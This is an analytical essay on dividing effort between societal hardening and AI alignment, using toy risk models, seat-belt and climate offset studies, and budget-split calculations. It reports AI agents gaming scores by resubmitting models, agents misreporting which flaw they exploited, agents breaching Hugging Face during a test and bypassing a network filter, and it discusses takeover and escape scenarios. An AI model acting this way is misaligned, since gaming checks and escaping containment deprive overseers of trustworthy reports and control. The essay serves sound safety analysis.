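An unfixed flaw is most dangerous if attackers can find it too, and the evidence suggests that attackers with similar tools often would. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the company's partner Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and that the security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. Another security company, VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's published findings and identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These overlaps were between people trying to help, and an attacker who found the same flaws would not report them.

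Partial repair may then add little. Suppose a system has ten flaws, each enough to break in, and an attacking AI has an even chance of finding each one. It will almost certainly find at least one. If nine are fixed, its chance of breaking in is still 50%. The tenth patch brings that chance to zero, lowering the risk by about as much as the other nine combined. In this situation, a 12% repair rate gains almost no time, while a 100% rate could gain a lot.

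Even fixing every flaw that an AI finds would protect only against AI of about the same strength. In June, OpenAI found just over 24 flaws of this kind in Linux with an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). In October, it found 948. The two runs may have differed in scale, but the increase is so large that the October model probably missed some flaws too. Schneier expects the supply of flaws to run out eventually, and he may be right, but it hadn't by November.

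Defenders who patch with the best available AI can therefore keep the threshold near the frontier, and how far below it they fall depends on the delay between finding and fixing a bug. The PHP repair is a favourable case because maintainers, security companies and eventually the White House coordinated the response. It took two months, which is a little under half a doubling at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time. A repair that takes six months leaves defenders 1.3 doublings behind. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects similar findings "to increase sharply in the coming months", and a response on the PHP scale for each of them seems unlikely.

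Installing patches adds a further delay. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. But its security team used Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Attackers also target the channels that deliver patches. The Atlantic Council points to two outbreaks of self-replicating malicious code in the registries from which developers download software.

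This evidence bears on the disagreement between the second and third views. Much of the delay comes from people having to check findings, write reports, and review and install patches. The second view treats alignment and hardening as complements because AI that people could trust to do these jobs unsupervised would make hardening much faster. The evidence so far is mostly about whether AI is reliable, rather than whether it has hidden aims. In one early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful attacks, and human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Better checks fixed that problem, but it would be risky to rely on them if the agents were trying to leave a flaw open.

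### Slower physical defences

A software patch can be copied for free, but air filters and germicidal lamps have to be manufactured, then installed and maintained building by building, so even a well-funded programme would take years. If a programme took two years and biological capability doubled as fast as performance on AISI's cyber tasks, capability would double five times before the programme finished. METR's and AISI's software tests don't give a doubling time for biology, so this comparison only illustrates the possible scale of the problem.

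As with patches, most of the benefit arrives late. Buterin guessed that better indoor air could cut transmission fourfold. If the equipment is in only half of the places where people infect one another, transmission falls to a quarter in those places and stays the same elsewhere, so the total cut is only 1.6-fold. At 90% coverage, the cut is about threefold.

Physical measures do have the large advantage of going out of date slowly. A stronger AI can find flaws that the last one missed in the same software, but it can't make an airborne virus pass through a filter that stops particles of that size. It would have to use another route, such as food or insects. Filters that took two years to install could therefore still be buying time long after software patches from the same year had stopped helping.

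Screening orders for synthetic DNA falls somewhere between the two. It relies largely on software and customer checks, so a company that already screens can update its list of dangerous sequences quickly. Getting every supplier to screen is harder, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that governments have done little here, which suggests the delay would be more political than technical. Faster patching wouldn't make up for that delay, because the difficulty of a takeover depends on the easiest route.

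### What automated researchers can do with the time

If hardening does buy some months, the best evidence that AI could put them to use comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built a team of five AI agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to train one fault at a time out of a small AI model. The ten faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and giving in to tricks that get round a model's safety training. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its score on several public tests. They repeated this process, sharing their results, until the scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed.

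To guard against misleading successes, Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from the agents, didn't let them copy answers from a stronger model, and didn't count methods that damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on another test that the agents didn't know existed, and it worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the faults but didn't eliminate them. In trial runs on the model's tendency to agree with mistaken beliefs, the full system closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

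The agents beat human researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with safety experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well it works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. It does show that the agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour each in computing costs, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

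A smaller experiment comes closer to Carlsmith's safety loop. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result covers only ten chosen faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

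The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these attempts, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the experiment didn't test deliberate sabotage.

Extra months may add surprisingly little to work like this when the faults have good tests. The agents did most of what they could within two days. They would have to repeat the work on each new model, and people would have to build new tests, but neither job obviously needs the year or more that proponents of hardening hope to gain. Extra time helps more with problems that nobody can score automatically. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow there as well, because some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, so each experiment takes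 far longer.

The evidence on less structured research is weaker and less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested Opus 4.8 agents on two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a tiny sample, and neither result is strong evidence about alignment in particular. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. Yet people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security). At that rate, human supervision would still limit how much research an extra month produces.

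Extra time could also go to waste if a safety assessment is convincing but wrong, a risk that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. People who knew they had failed to align the next system would welcome another six months, but people misled by such an assessment wouldn't use the time because they would think the work was finished.

The time-buying model can reflect this difference by treating the two kinds of problem separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 50 percentage points of risk come from faults that agents can measure and fix quickly (k × A = 4 per year) and 30 from problems that are hard to check (k × A = 0.2). Lengthening the interval from one year to two then prevents 4.8 points of risk, all but 0.4 of them from the hard-to-check problems. The extra year prevents 4.5 points if automation doubles the research effort on the measurable faults alone, and 7.0 if it doubles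 the effort on the hard-to-check problems alone.

So hardening can become more or less valuable depending on which kind of alignment research AI speeds up. Chen and colleagues have shown rapid progress on the kind that, in this example, makes alignment and hardening weak substitutes. The third view depends on progress on the other kind, and the results of Kirgis and colleagues and of OpenAI suggest that this research still relied heavily on people in 2026.

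## Whether success on one side weakens effort on the other

The models so far vary the amount of hardening and hold alignment effort fixed. In practice, developers who think society could cope with a misaligned AI may spend less on alignment or release their AI sooner. Governments that think AI companies have solved alignment may put off hardening. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and it could undo much of the predicted benefit.

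### When the response cancels the benefit

In the product model, where risk is m × d, cutting d from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the risk from 40% to 20% if m stays at 0.5. If developers relax and m rises to 0.7, the risk falls only to 28%, so their response cancels 8 of the 20 percentage points that hardening would have removed.

A rise in m cancels the benefit of hardening if m rises by the same factor as d falls. In this example d halves, so m would have to double to 1, which would make misalignment certain. A smaller reduction in d is easier to offset. If hardening lowers d only from 0.8 to 0.7, a rise in m from 0.5 to about 0.57 cancels the benefit, and a rise to 0.7 increases the risk from 40% to 49%. A smaller rise in m is also enough when alignment is going well, since an m of 0.1 has to reach only 0.2 to cancel a halving of d.

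The general formula adds the response to the marginal value of hardening:

dS/dH = ∂S/∂H + ∂S/∂A × dA/dH

The last factor, dA/dH, is the change in alignment effort that an extra unit of hardening causes. If it is negative, hardening achieves less than its marginal value suggests. A planner who knew the two efforts were substitutes might also cut alignment work as defences improved and spend the savings elsewhere. That could be sensible for somebody who bears the whole risk, but a developer bears only a small part of it and so may cut back further than society would want.

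In the time-buying model, developers could offset hardening by moving faster. Suppose the defence threshold is three doublings of capability away and each doubling takes four months. Hardening that raises the threshold by one doubling should extend the time to reach it from 12 months to 16. But if developers feel safer and speed up to one doubling every three months, they still reach the higher threshold in 12 months.

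### What happened when cars became safer

Nobody has measured dA/dH for AI, but economists have studied the same kind of response in drivers for half a century. The work began with Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper on the first US car-safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset almost all of this benefit by taking more risks, which led to more accidents and pedestrian deaths. He has since called the paper "a primitive piece of work", but says in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his critics accept that drivers respond and disagree with him about how much.

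Later estimates of the offset vary widely. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offset but thought the devices' direct benefits far outweighed it. In *New estimates of offsetting behavior and their implications for automobile safety regulation*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) judged the offset important, though their estimate was imprecise.

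Seat-belt laws provide a better test because US states adopted them at different times. If wearing a belt makes drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, since belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the US road-safety agency estimated, and found no significant sign of riskier driving. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data, which had ended in 1997, to 2019. They found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9%. In most of their analyses, deaths among people outside vehicles didn't rise. A few showed an increase, mainly where states had tightened an existing law and the analysis gave populous states more weight.

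Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag. They found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. However, their original sample contained only 32 accidents with a possible or evident injury. Engineers had expected early airbags to cut the chance of injury by 20%, an effect that would be hard to detect in so few accidents.

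Part of the disagreement comes from what each kind of study can measure. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that a crash test measures a seat belt's effect while holding the driver's behaviour fixed. Police records have a different limitation, because they omit trips on which nothing went wrong. Tests of society's defences against AI have the same limitation as crash tests. A simulated attack on a hardened network can show how much harder the network has become to break into, but not whether an AI company would respond by releasing its next model a month earlier.

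Racing drivers may resemble AI developers more than commuters do, because both can lose ground to rivals by being cautious. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, so that on average the safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same. This is one study of an unusual group who chose a dangerous job, but it suggests that riskier behavior can fully offset safety improvements when people compete on speed.

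### Whether a fallback weakens support for the main effort

Like developers, voters and officials could lose interest in alignment once they hear that society has good defences. Climate researchers have tested a similar worry, that people who learn about ways to live with warming will care less about cutting emissions.

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. Some versions presented it as a way to improve efficiency or cut emissions, and another as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than those who read the other versions. The effect didn't reappear in a second experiment, but neither experiment found evidence that talking about adaptation reduces support for cutting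 emissions.

Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth is a harder test, because it sounds like an easy alternative to cutting emissions. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and in one of them reading about it reduced support for cutting emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tried to improve on these experiments with 2,284 Americans. They hid the study's purpose by mixing the climate text with others on abortion and gene editing, and let participants donate money they had just earned. People who had read about reflecting sunlight were not significantly less willing to donate to climate charities or support a carbon tax, and statistical tests gave evidence against any large effect. Participants had less than 50 pence each to donate, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with a lot at stake.

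In a laboratory game, having a fallback raised effort on prevention. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) put 120 students into groups of three and gave each player 100 tokens a round to keep or spend on preventing a shared loss. Some groups could later use a free but imperfect technology to limit the damage. Players with this option spent an average of 41 tokens on prevention, compared with 33 for players without it.

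Cherry and colleagues suggest that fear of the technology may explain this result. Whichever player wanted the most of it set the level for everybody, and groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them. The other players could reduce the need for it by spending on prevention. Air filters and patched software don't threaten people in this way, so this reason for extra effort probably doesn't apply to most hardening. It might apply to giving AI systems control of a country's defences.

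These experiments suggest that public support for alignment is unlikely to collapse. They provide much less evidence about how the companies and officials who set budgets would respond. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo mention another game in which players acting as citizens didn't reduce their effort when they had a fallback, but players acting as policymakers partly expected them to. If officials make the same mistake about AI, they might hold back useful defences for fear of weakening public support for alignment.

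### Small failures as warnings

Hardening could also reduce alignment effort without making anyone feel safer. If defences stop the small failures that would have alarmed people, developers may learn too late that their systems are misaligned.

Suppose a serious but survivable incident has an 80% chance of happening before any AI could take over, and that developers who see one respond by lowering m from 0.5 to 0.3. On average m is then 0.34, and with d at 0.8 the risk is 27.2%. Now suppose hardening halves both d and the chance of a warning. The average m rises to 0.42, and the risk is 16.8%. It would have been 13.6% if the warnings had stayed as frequent, so having fewer warnings adds 3.2 points. If developers respond to only one incident in four, the increase is 0.8 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that hardening can remove many warnings and still reduce the risk considerably.

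The July breach by OpenAI's agents shows how an incident can change developers' behaviour. It began during a test of the agents' hacking ability and hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that it had held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had also paused similar training of its latest models for two weeks.

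At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI had announced a much broader pause, covering its most capable models, after another of its agents got past a network filter.

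The pauses are well documented, but their causes are less certain. By early August, OpenAI also thought its next model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, which would have been a reason for caution even without the breach. It isn't known whether the pauses lowered m. Stopping a training run gives researchers time, but they still have to find and fix what went wrong.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, according to its incident report, discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. A defence that detects an intruder and leads to a public report can limit the damage and still warn developers, whereas silently blocking the intruder prevents the harm but gives developers no such warning. Funders could therefore preserve much of the warning by paying for monitoring and incident reporting alongside stronger barriers.

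Hardening is unlikely to prevent every accident that could serve as a warning. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Adding AI agents to such systems should produce more accidents. Jackson sees a positive side to failures that do little damage, because they show that people are learning to use a new technology, but he warns that learning this way could become too damaging.

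People can also ignore warnings. Jackson lists AI agents that have leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code, yet firms are still expanding their use of AI. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that he cites, only one in five firms already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Political reactions to the summer's incidents were mixed. The US president rejected AI guardrails in September, according to Axios in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. Later that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. If governments usually respond this way, preventing incidents through hardening would remove little of the motivation to make AI safer, though the developers' pauses are evidence that it would remove some.

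### When competition sets the pace

A developer may not change its alignment effort when society's defences improve, because it never paid much attention to those defences. Anthropic's policy change in February is some evidence for this. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This condition depends on how close its rivals are, regardless of societal defences such as hospital network security or stockpiles of air filters.

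If competition sets alignment effort this way, dA/dH is close to zero and the original formulas are nearly right. But the same competition may also keep m high, which would be bad. A company's policy also doesn't settle how it will act. Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer despite strong competition, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on slowing progress.

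A different problem arises if developers or countries are holding back because they fear a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 10% if neither rushes, 50% if one country rushes ahead alone, and 60% if its rival gets there first. When the other side is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may persuade a country to go slowly too. But if the other side is already rushing, the safer choice in this example is to rush as well.

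Hardening can change these incentives enough to increase the overall risk. Suppose it halves every one of Carlsmith's risks, and that each country would accept 30 extra percentage points of extinction risk to win. Before hardening, rushing added 40 points, so both countries held back and the risk was 10%. After hardening, rushing adds only 20 points, so at least one country rushes and the risk rises to 25% or more. If both countries had already been rushing, hardening would have halved the risk without changing their behaviour.

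This example is conjecture, and it assumes governments that weigh extinction risk carefully and still accept a lot of it. Carlsmith points out that some actors don't believe in the risk and will rush whatever others do, so hardening would not weaken any restraint on their part. But the example does show that a funder should worry most about an offset when fear is holding back a race that would otherwise start. In that case, an agreement to go slowly that didn't depend on fear alone would make hardening safer.

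Hardening could also weaken the motive to race for advanced AI. Jackson argues that a country which reaches advanced AI second could still overtake the first if it suffers less damage from AI accidents. Leaders who believed this would have less to fear from coming second. But hardening reduces the cost of failures, which makes each new use of AI more profitable, so firms might adopt AI faster. There is no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

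### Shared people, money and computing power

Alignment effort may also fall as hardening grows, even if nobody feels safer, because the two compete for the same resources. If every extra dollar for hardening comes from an alignment budget, moving it lowers overall risk only when it does more good in hardening than it would have done in alignment.

The overlap varies widely by project. Security engineers who search for software flaws could instead work on isolating dangerous models inside an AI company. Automated work on either side uses computing power. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million, which would pay for about 300,000 hours of work by automated alignment researchers like those of Chen and colleagues. A company as large as OpenAI can afford both, so the Linux search didn't necessarily displace any such work.

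Hardening work such as installing ventilation or storing emergency food takes hardly anyone away from alignment research, because it requires different skills. Jackson describes useful work for local governments, infrastructure operators and households, modelled partly on civil defence. The two efforts could still compete for money and officials' time, but these may grow if resilience attracts people who care about national competitiveness and have no particular interest in alignment. Carlsmith likewise expects that political will for AI safety might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. A funder who assumes that the amount of attention is fixed could therefore overestimate how much one effort takes from the other.

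Some security work benefits both sides directly. Fixing flaws in Linux, for instance, protects hospitals and makes it harder for a model to escape from a company that is testing it. Researchers could then study more capable systems with less danger. Suppose hardening cuts d from 0.8 to 0.4 and, by making such experiments safer, helps researchers lower m from 0.5 to 0.45. The risk falls to 18%, compared with 20% if the work had protected only society. Nobody has measured this benefit either, but the July breach makes it plausible, since a containment failure at one company became an attack on another.

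## How the answer changes the division of a budget

A funder who knows whether hardening and alignment are substitutes still has to decide how much to give each. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a simple way to start. They describe three layers of defence against any extinction risk. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets at least some people survive and rebuild. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is

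p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Alignment belongs mainly to the prevention layer and hardening mainly to the other two, so c corresponds roughly to m in the product model, and g × e corresponds roughly to d.

### The halving rule

Halving any one of the three factors halves p, whatever the other two are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which factor they could halve the most times. Comparing absolute reductions can mislead, because lowering a factor from 0.9 to 0.8 removes a ninth of the risk, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half.

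A factor close to 1 is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid causes any catastrophe, it will very likely cause a global one, and people could do little at that stage to stop it. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. A misaligned superintelligence may pose a similar problem for hardening, because it could anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them. Somebody who thinks d is close to 1 and hard to reduce should favour alignment, unless they also think, as MIRI does, that m is close to 1 and current research can't reduce it.

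The rule also shows why the sign of the cross-derivative matters less for a fixed budget than one might expect. The lowest product has the lowest logarithm, and in the product model

ln p = ln m(A) + ln d(H)

Alignment affects only one term and hardening only the other, so the best split doesn't depend on the starting values of m and d. If m starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5, hardening prevents a fifth as many percentage points of risk, but so does alignment work that lowers m by a given proportion. The ranking of projects stays the same, though a lower m weakens the case for spending the budget on AI risk rather than on other problems.

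Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget over all the layers that have a decent chance of working, because the cheapest projects in any one layer run out. A small budget may be spent before that happens, so their advice applies mainly to funders with a lot to spend. They acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers, such as when travel restrictions in a pandemic slow research on a treatment. The second and third views of hardening depend on such interactions, so the advice needs to be extended to cover them.

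### Ten units in the product model

The examples below divide 10 units of budget. All the numbers are invented, and they illustrate how the assumptions affect the split.

Suppose each unit of alignment removes 20% of the remaining m, and each unit of hardening removes 10% of the remaining d. With m at 0.5 and d at 0.8, the risk starts at 40%. Spending a budget of 10 units entirely on alignment cuts the risk to 4.3%, an even split cuts it to 7.7%, and spending everything on hardening cuts it to 13.9%. Alignment should get all 10 units because each unit removes a larger percentage than a unit of hardening does, and neither percentage falls as more is spent.

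Returns usually diminish, however. Suppose m is proportional to 1/(1 + A)² and d to 1/(1 + H). The next small amount of alignment then cuts the risk by a proportion 2/(1 + A) per unit, and the next small amount of hardening by 1/(1 + H). At the best split, these are equal:

2/(1 + A) = 1/(1 + H), with A + H = 10

The best split is 7 units for alignment and 3 for hardening, which cuts the risk 256-fold, compared with 121-fold if alignment gets everything and 11-fold if hardening does. No real programme is likely to do nearly this well, but the example shows that substitutes can both deserve a substantial share. An even split would still cut the risk 216-fold, so a moderate mistake in the division makes relatively little difference.

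The best division depends on the size of the budget, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expected. With these formulas, the first unit should go entirely to alignment. After that, alignment should get two-thirds of each additional unit and hardening one-third.

Hardening gets a larger share if it consists of two layers whose returns diminish separately. Suppose response and resilience each reduce a separate factor to a level proportional to 1/(1 + spending). The best split is then 5.5 units for alignment and 2.25 each for response and resilience, so hardening gets 4.5 units instead of 3.

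Past spending also changes the best use of new money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a funding gap in resilience, where known investments are small relative to the possible scale of the risks. AI developers bear only part of the potential losses, so they have little incentive to pay for defences. If alignment had already received the equivalent of 4 more units than hardening, the best split of the next 10 would be 5.7 and 4.3. Alignment is also a small field, so nobody knows how large this adjustment should be.

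Most funders control only part of the total budget. If others had already put 9 units into alignment and none into hardening, one more unit of alignment would cut the risk by 17%, while the first unit of hardening would halve it. A funder with a single unit should therefore give it all to hardening, even though the best overall split favours alignment. The other funders might respond by moving their money, so this funder also has to guess how.

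### Damage short of catastrophe

The halving rule counts only the final outcome. A funder who also cares about people harmed along the way has a reason to favour the earlier layers, which are needed more often. On this argument, prevention should get more than response, and response more than resilience.

The last example can test how much this matters. Suppose that an attack which society survives does a fraction L of the damage of a full catastrophe. The expected damage is then

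m × (d + (1 − d) × L)

When d starts at 0.8, the best amount to spend on hardening falls from 3 units to 2.9 if L is 1%, and to 2.1 if L is 10%. The difference goes to alignment because it prevents every attack by a misaligned AI, while hardening turns some catastrophes into smaller disasters that still do harm.

The objection is right about which way the split should move, but how far depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a disaster that society survives. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations as thousands of times worse would hardly change the split. The calculation also slightly undervalues hardening, since measures such as offline backups and hospital generators reduce the damage from attacks that society survives.

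### When hardening might not work

Now suppose the two efforts have equal returns, with m = 1/(1 + A) and d = 1/(1 + H), so that the best split is 5 and 5. Suppose also that takeoff has an even chance of being so fast that hardening does nothing and d stays at 1. The average risk is

1/(1 + A) × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(1 + H))

Hardening's best share falls by more than half, to about 1.6 units, because most of the remaining risk comes from the fast takeoff, where only alignment helps. With an even split, the risk is 1 in 6 in that case and 1 in 36 if hardening works, so the fast takeoff accounts for six-sevenths of the average risk. Keeping the even split would leave an average risk of 9.7%, slightly more than the 9.1% from spending nothing on hardening.

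Smaller doubts have smaller effects. Hardening should get 3.7 units if it has a 10% chance of being useless, and 2.7 units if the chance is 25%. It should get nothing only if the chance is above about 91%.

Doubts about alignment research shift the budget toward hardening. If alignment research had an even chance of achieving nothing and hardening were reliable, alignment would get 1.6 units and hardening 8.4. If each had an even chance of failing, independently of the other, the best split would again be 5 and 5. Doubts about hardening are therefore a reason to favor alignment only if the funder considers alignment research less speculative.

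People who hold the second view think that alignment also affects whether hardening works, since defenders need AI they can trust. Suppose hardening works with probability A/(1 + A), where A is the number of units spent on alignment. This probability is zero without alignment work and approaches 1 as A grows. The best split of 10 units is then 7 for alignment and 3 for hardening. With only 2 units, hardening should get about 0.3. The two efforts are complements for the first unit of alignment and substitutes after that. Someone who accepts that hardening depends on alignment can therefore still fund both if the budget is large enough to make success in alignment likely. Hardening would get less if 7 units of alignment gave it much less than the 7-in-8 chance of working assumed here.

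In the fast-takeoff example, the best split leaves an average risk of 7.4%. If the funder could learn in advance whether hardening would work, and divide the money accordingly, the average would fall to 5.9%. Without that knowledge, the same reduction would take about 2.2 extra units of budget. No study could settle whether hardening would work, but the potential value of better information is a reason to spend some of the budget on measuring how well defences hold, for instance by testing capable models against networks with active defenders.

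### Stronger attackers

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find a sharper switch in a model of AI-assisted attacks on the financial system. A defender divides a budget between prevention, which removes an attacker's means of doing irreversible damage, and detection, which limits damage that people can undo. Detection has a perverse effect in the model, because attackers who expect it put more of their effort into irreversible attacks that monitoring misses. If X is spending on detection and P is spending on prevention, the total risk is

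r × exp(−X) + λ × (1 + δ × X) × exp(−2P)

Here r is the reversible harm without any detection, λ is the attacker's capability, and δ is the strength of the perverse effect. With a total budget of B, detection should get nothing once λ reaches

λ* = r × exp(2B) / (2 + δ)

For example, if r is 1, δ is 0.5 and the budget is 2 units, the whole budget should go to prevention once λ reaches about 22. With a budget of 3 units, the threshold rises to about 161, so the larger budget should still be split between both kinds of defence against a much stronger attacker.

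Nagaraj and Lee's prevention includes software patches, tight limits on what each program can access, and isolating systems from networks. These are all hardening rather than alignment, so their result is mostly about how to divide money within hardening, and it favours structural barriers over monitoring. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. The formula also leaves out the value of detection as a warning to developers.

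Only the possibility of a switch carries over from the model. If misaligned AI becomes capable enough, some kinds of defence may stop being worth funding altogether, but the model gives no reason to think this happens to hardening as a whole.

### Paying for time

In the time-buying model, let each of the 10 units be a team that works until an AI crosses the defence threshold. Without hardening, that happens in T0 years, and each hardening team adds b years. The total amount of alignment research, in team-years, is

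A × (T0 + b × H)

If T0 is 3 and b is 0.5, then 10 alignment teams complete 30 team-years. Moving two of them to hardening leaves 8 teams with 4 years each, or 32 team-years, which is the maximum. If b is 0.25, moving even one team reduces the total from 30 to 29.25, so hardening should get nothing.

For a budget of B teams, substituting A = B − H and setting the derivative to zero gives

H = B/2 − T0/(2b)

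This is positive only if B is greater than T0/b, which in the example means more than 6 teams when b is 0.5 and more than 12 when b is 0.25. When nearly every team works on alignment, moving one to hardening loses T0 years of its research but adds b years for each of the others, or about b × B in total. Hardening never gets more than half the budget, however large the budget is.

The best split of the budget doesn't depend on whether alignment and hardening are complements or substitutes, because the split that produces the most research always leaves the least risk. With T0 at 3 and b at 0.5, the best split is 8 and 2 both above and below the model's 63% turning point.

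A faster takeoff doesn't necessarily change the split either. Suppose the threshold is nine doublings of capability away and each hardening team raises it by 1.5 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, T0 is 3 years and b is 0.5. If each takes two months, both numbers halve, the ratio T0/b stays at 6, and the best split is still 8 and 2. But if progress speeds up only after the original threshold, T0 stays at 3 years while b falls to 0.25, and the best split gives hardening nothing. The case for buying time is weakest when AI progress speeds up late. It is also weaker if developers respond to better defences by moving faster, which lowers b.

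Better AI assistance in the last years would strengthen the case for hardening. If a year added by hardening produced twice as much research per team as an ordinary year, the effect would be the same as doubling b. With b at 0.25, hardening's share would rise from nothing to 2 teams. If the added years were four times as productive, its share would rise to 3.5 teams.

In the model, a longer interval also brings more years of funding. A philanthropist with a fixed sum has to spend less per year to fund the extra years. For that funder, the extra time helps only if research becomes more productive or consists of steps that have to happen in order.

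Hardening can also deserve a share of the budget if it stops some attacks as well as buying time. Suppose that b = 0.25, d = 1/(1 + H), and k = 0.1, which means that each team-year of alignment research removes about a tenth of the remaining misalignment risk. Hardening should then get about 3.5 of the 10 teams, but it would get none if it only bought time.

Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) uses a more detailed portfolio model, in which a single funder divides money between safety research and influence over how developers build AGI, or human-level AI. Influence includes personal connections and government policy, so it isn't the same as hardening. Under the model's standard assumptions, each gets roughly half the money. If either can fully replace the other, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper with the paper's chosen inputs.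 If neither can replace the other well, the funder has to spend heavily on influence, because there is much less of it to begin with.

Those results support the general point that existing stocks matter, as does the ease with which one effort can replace the other. But the inputs are guesses, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it leaves out the possibility of buying time.

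### When to spend

The best split over a decade may be a poor guide to the best split this year. Physical defences that take years to put in place, such as air filters, have to be funded first, because a late grant can't make up for the delay. Forethought argues that aligned superintelligence may solve some problems later, but that other problems will arrive before it does, and that some solutions work only if people start early.

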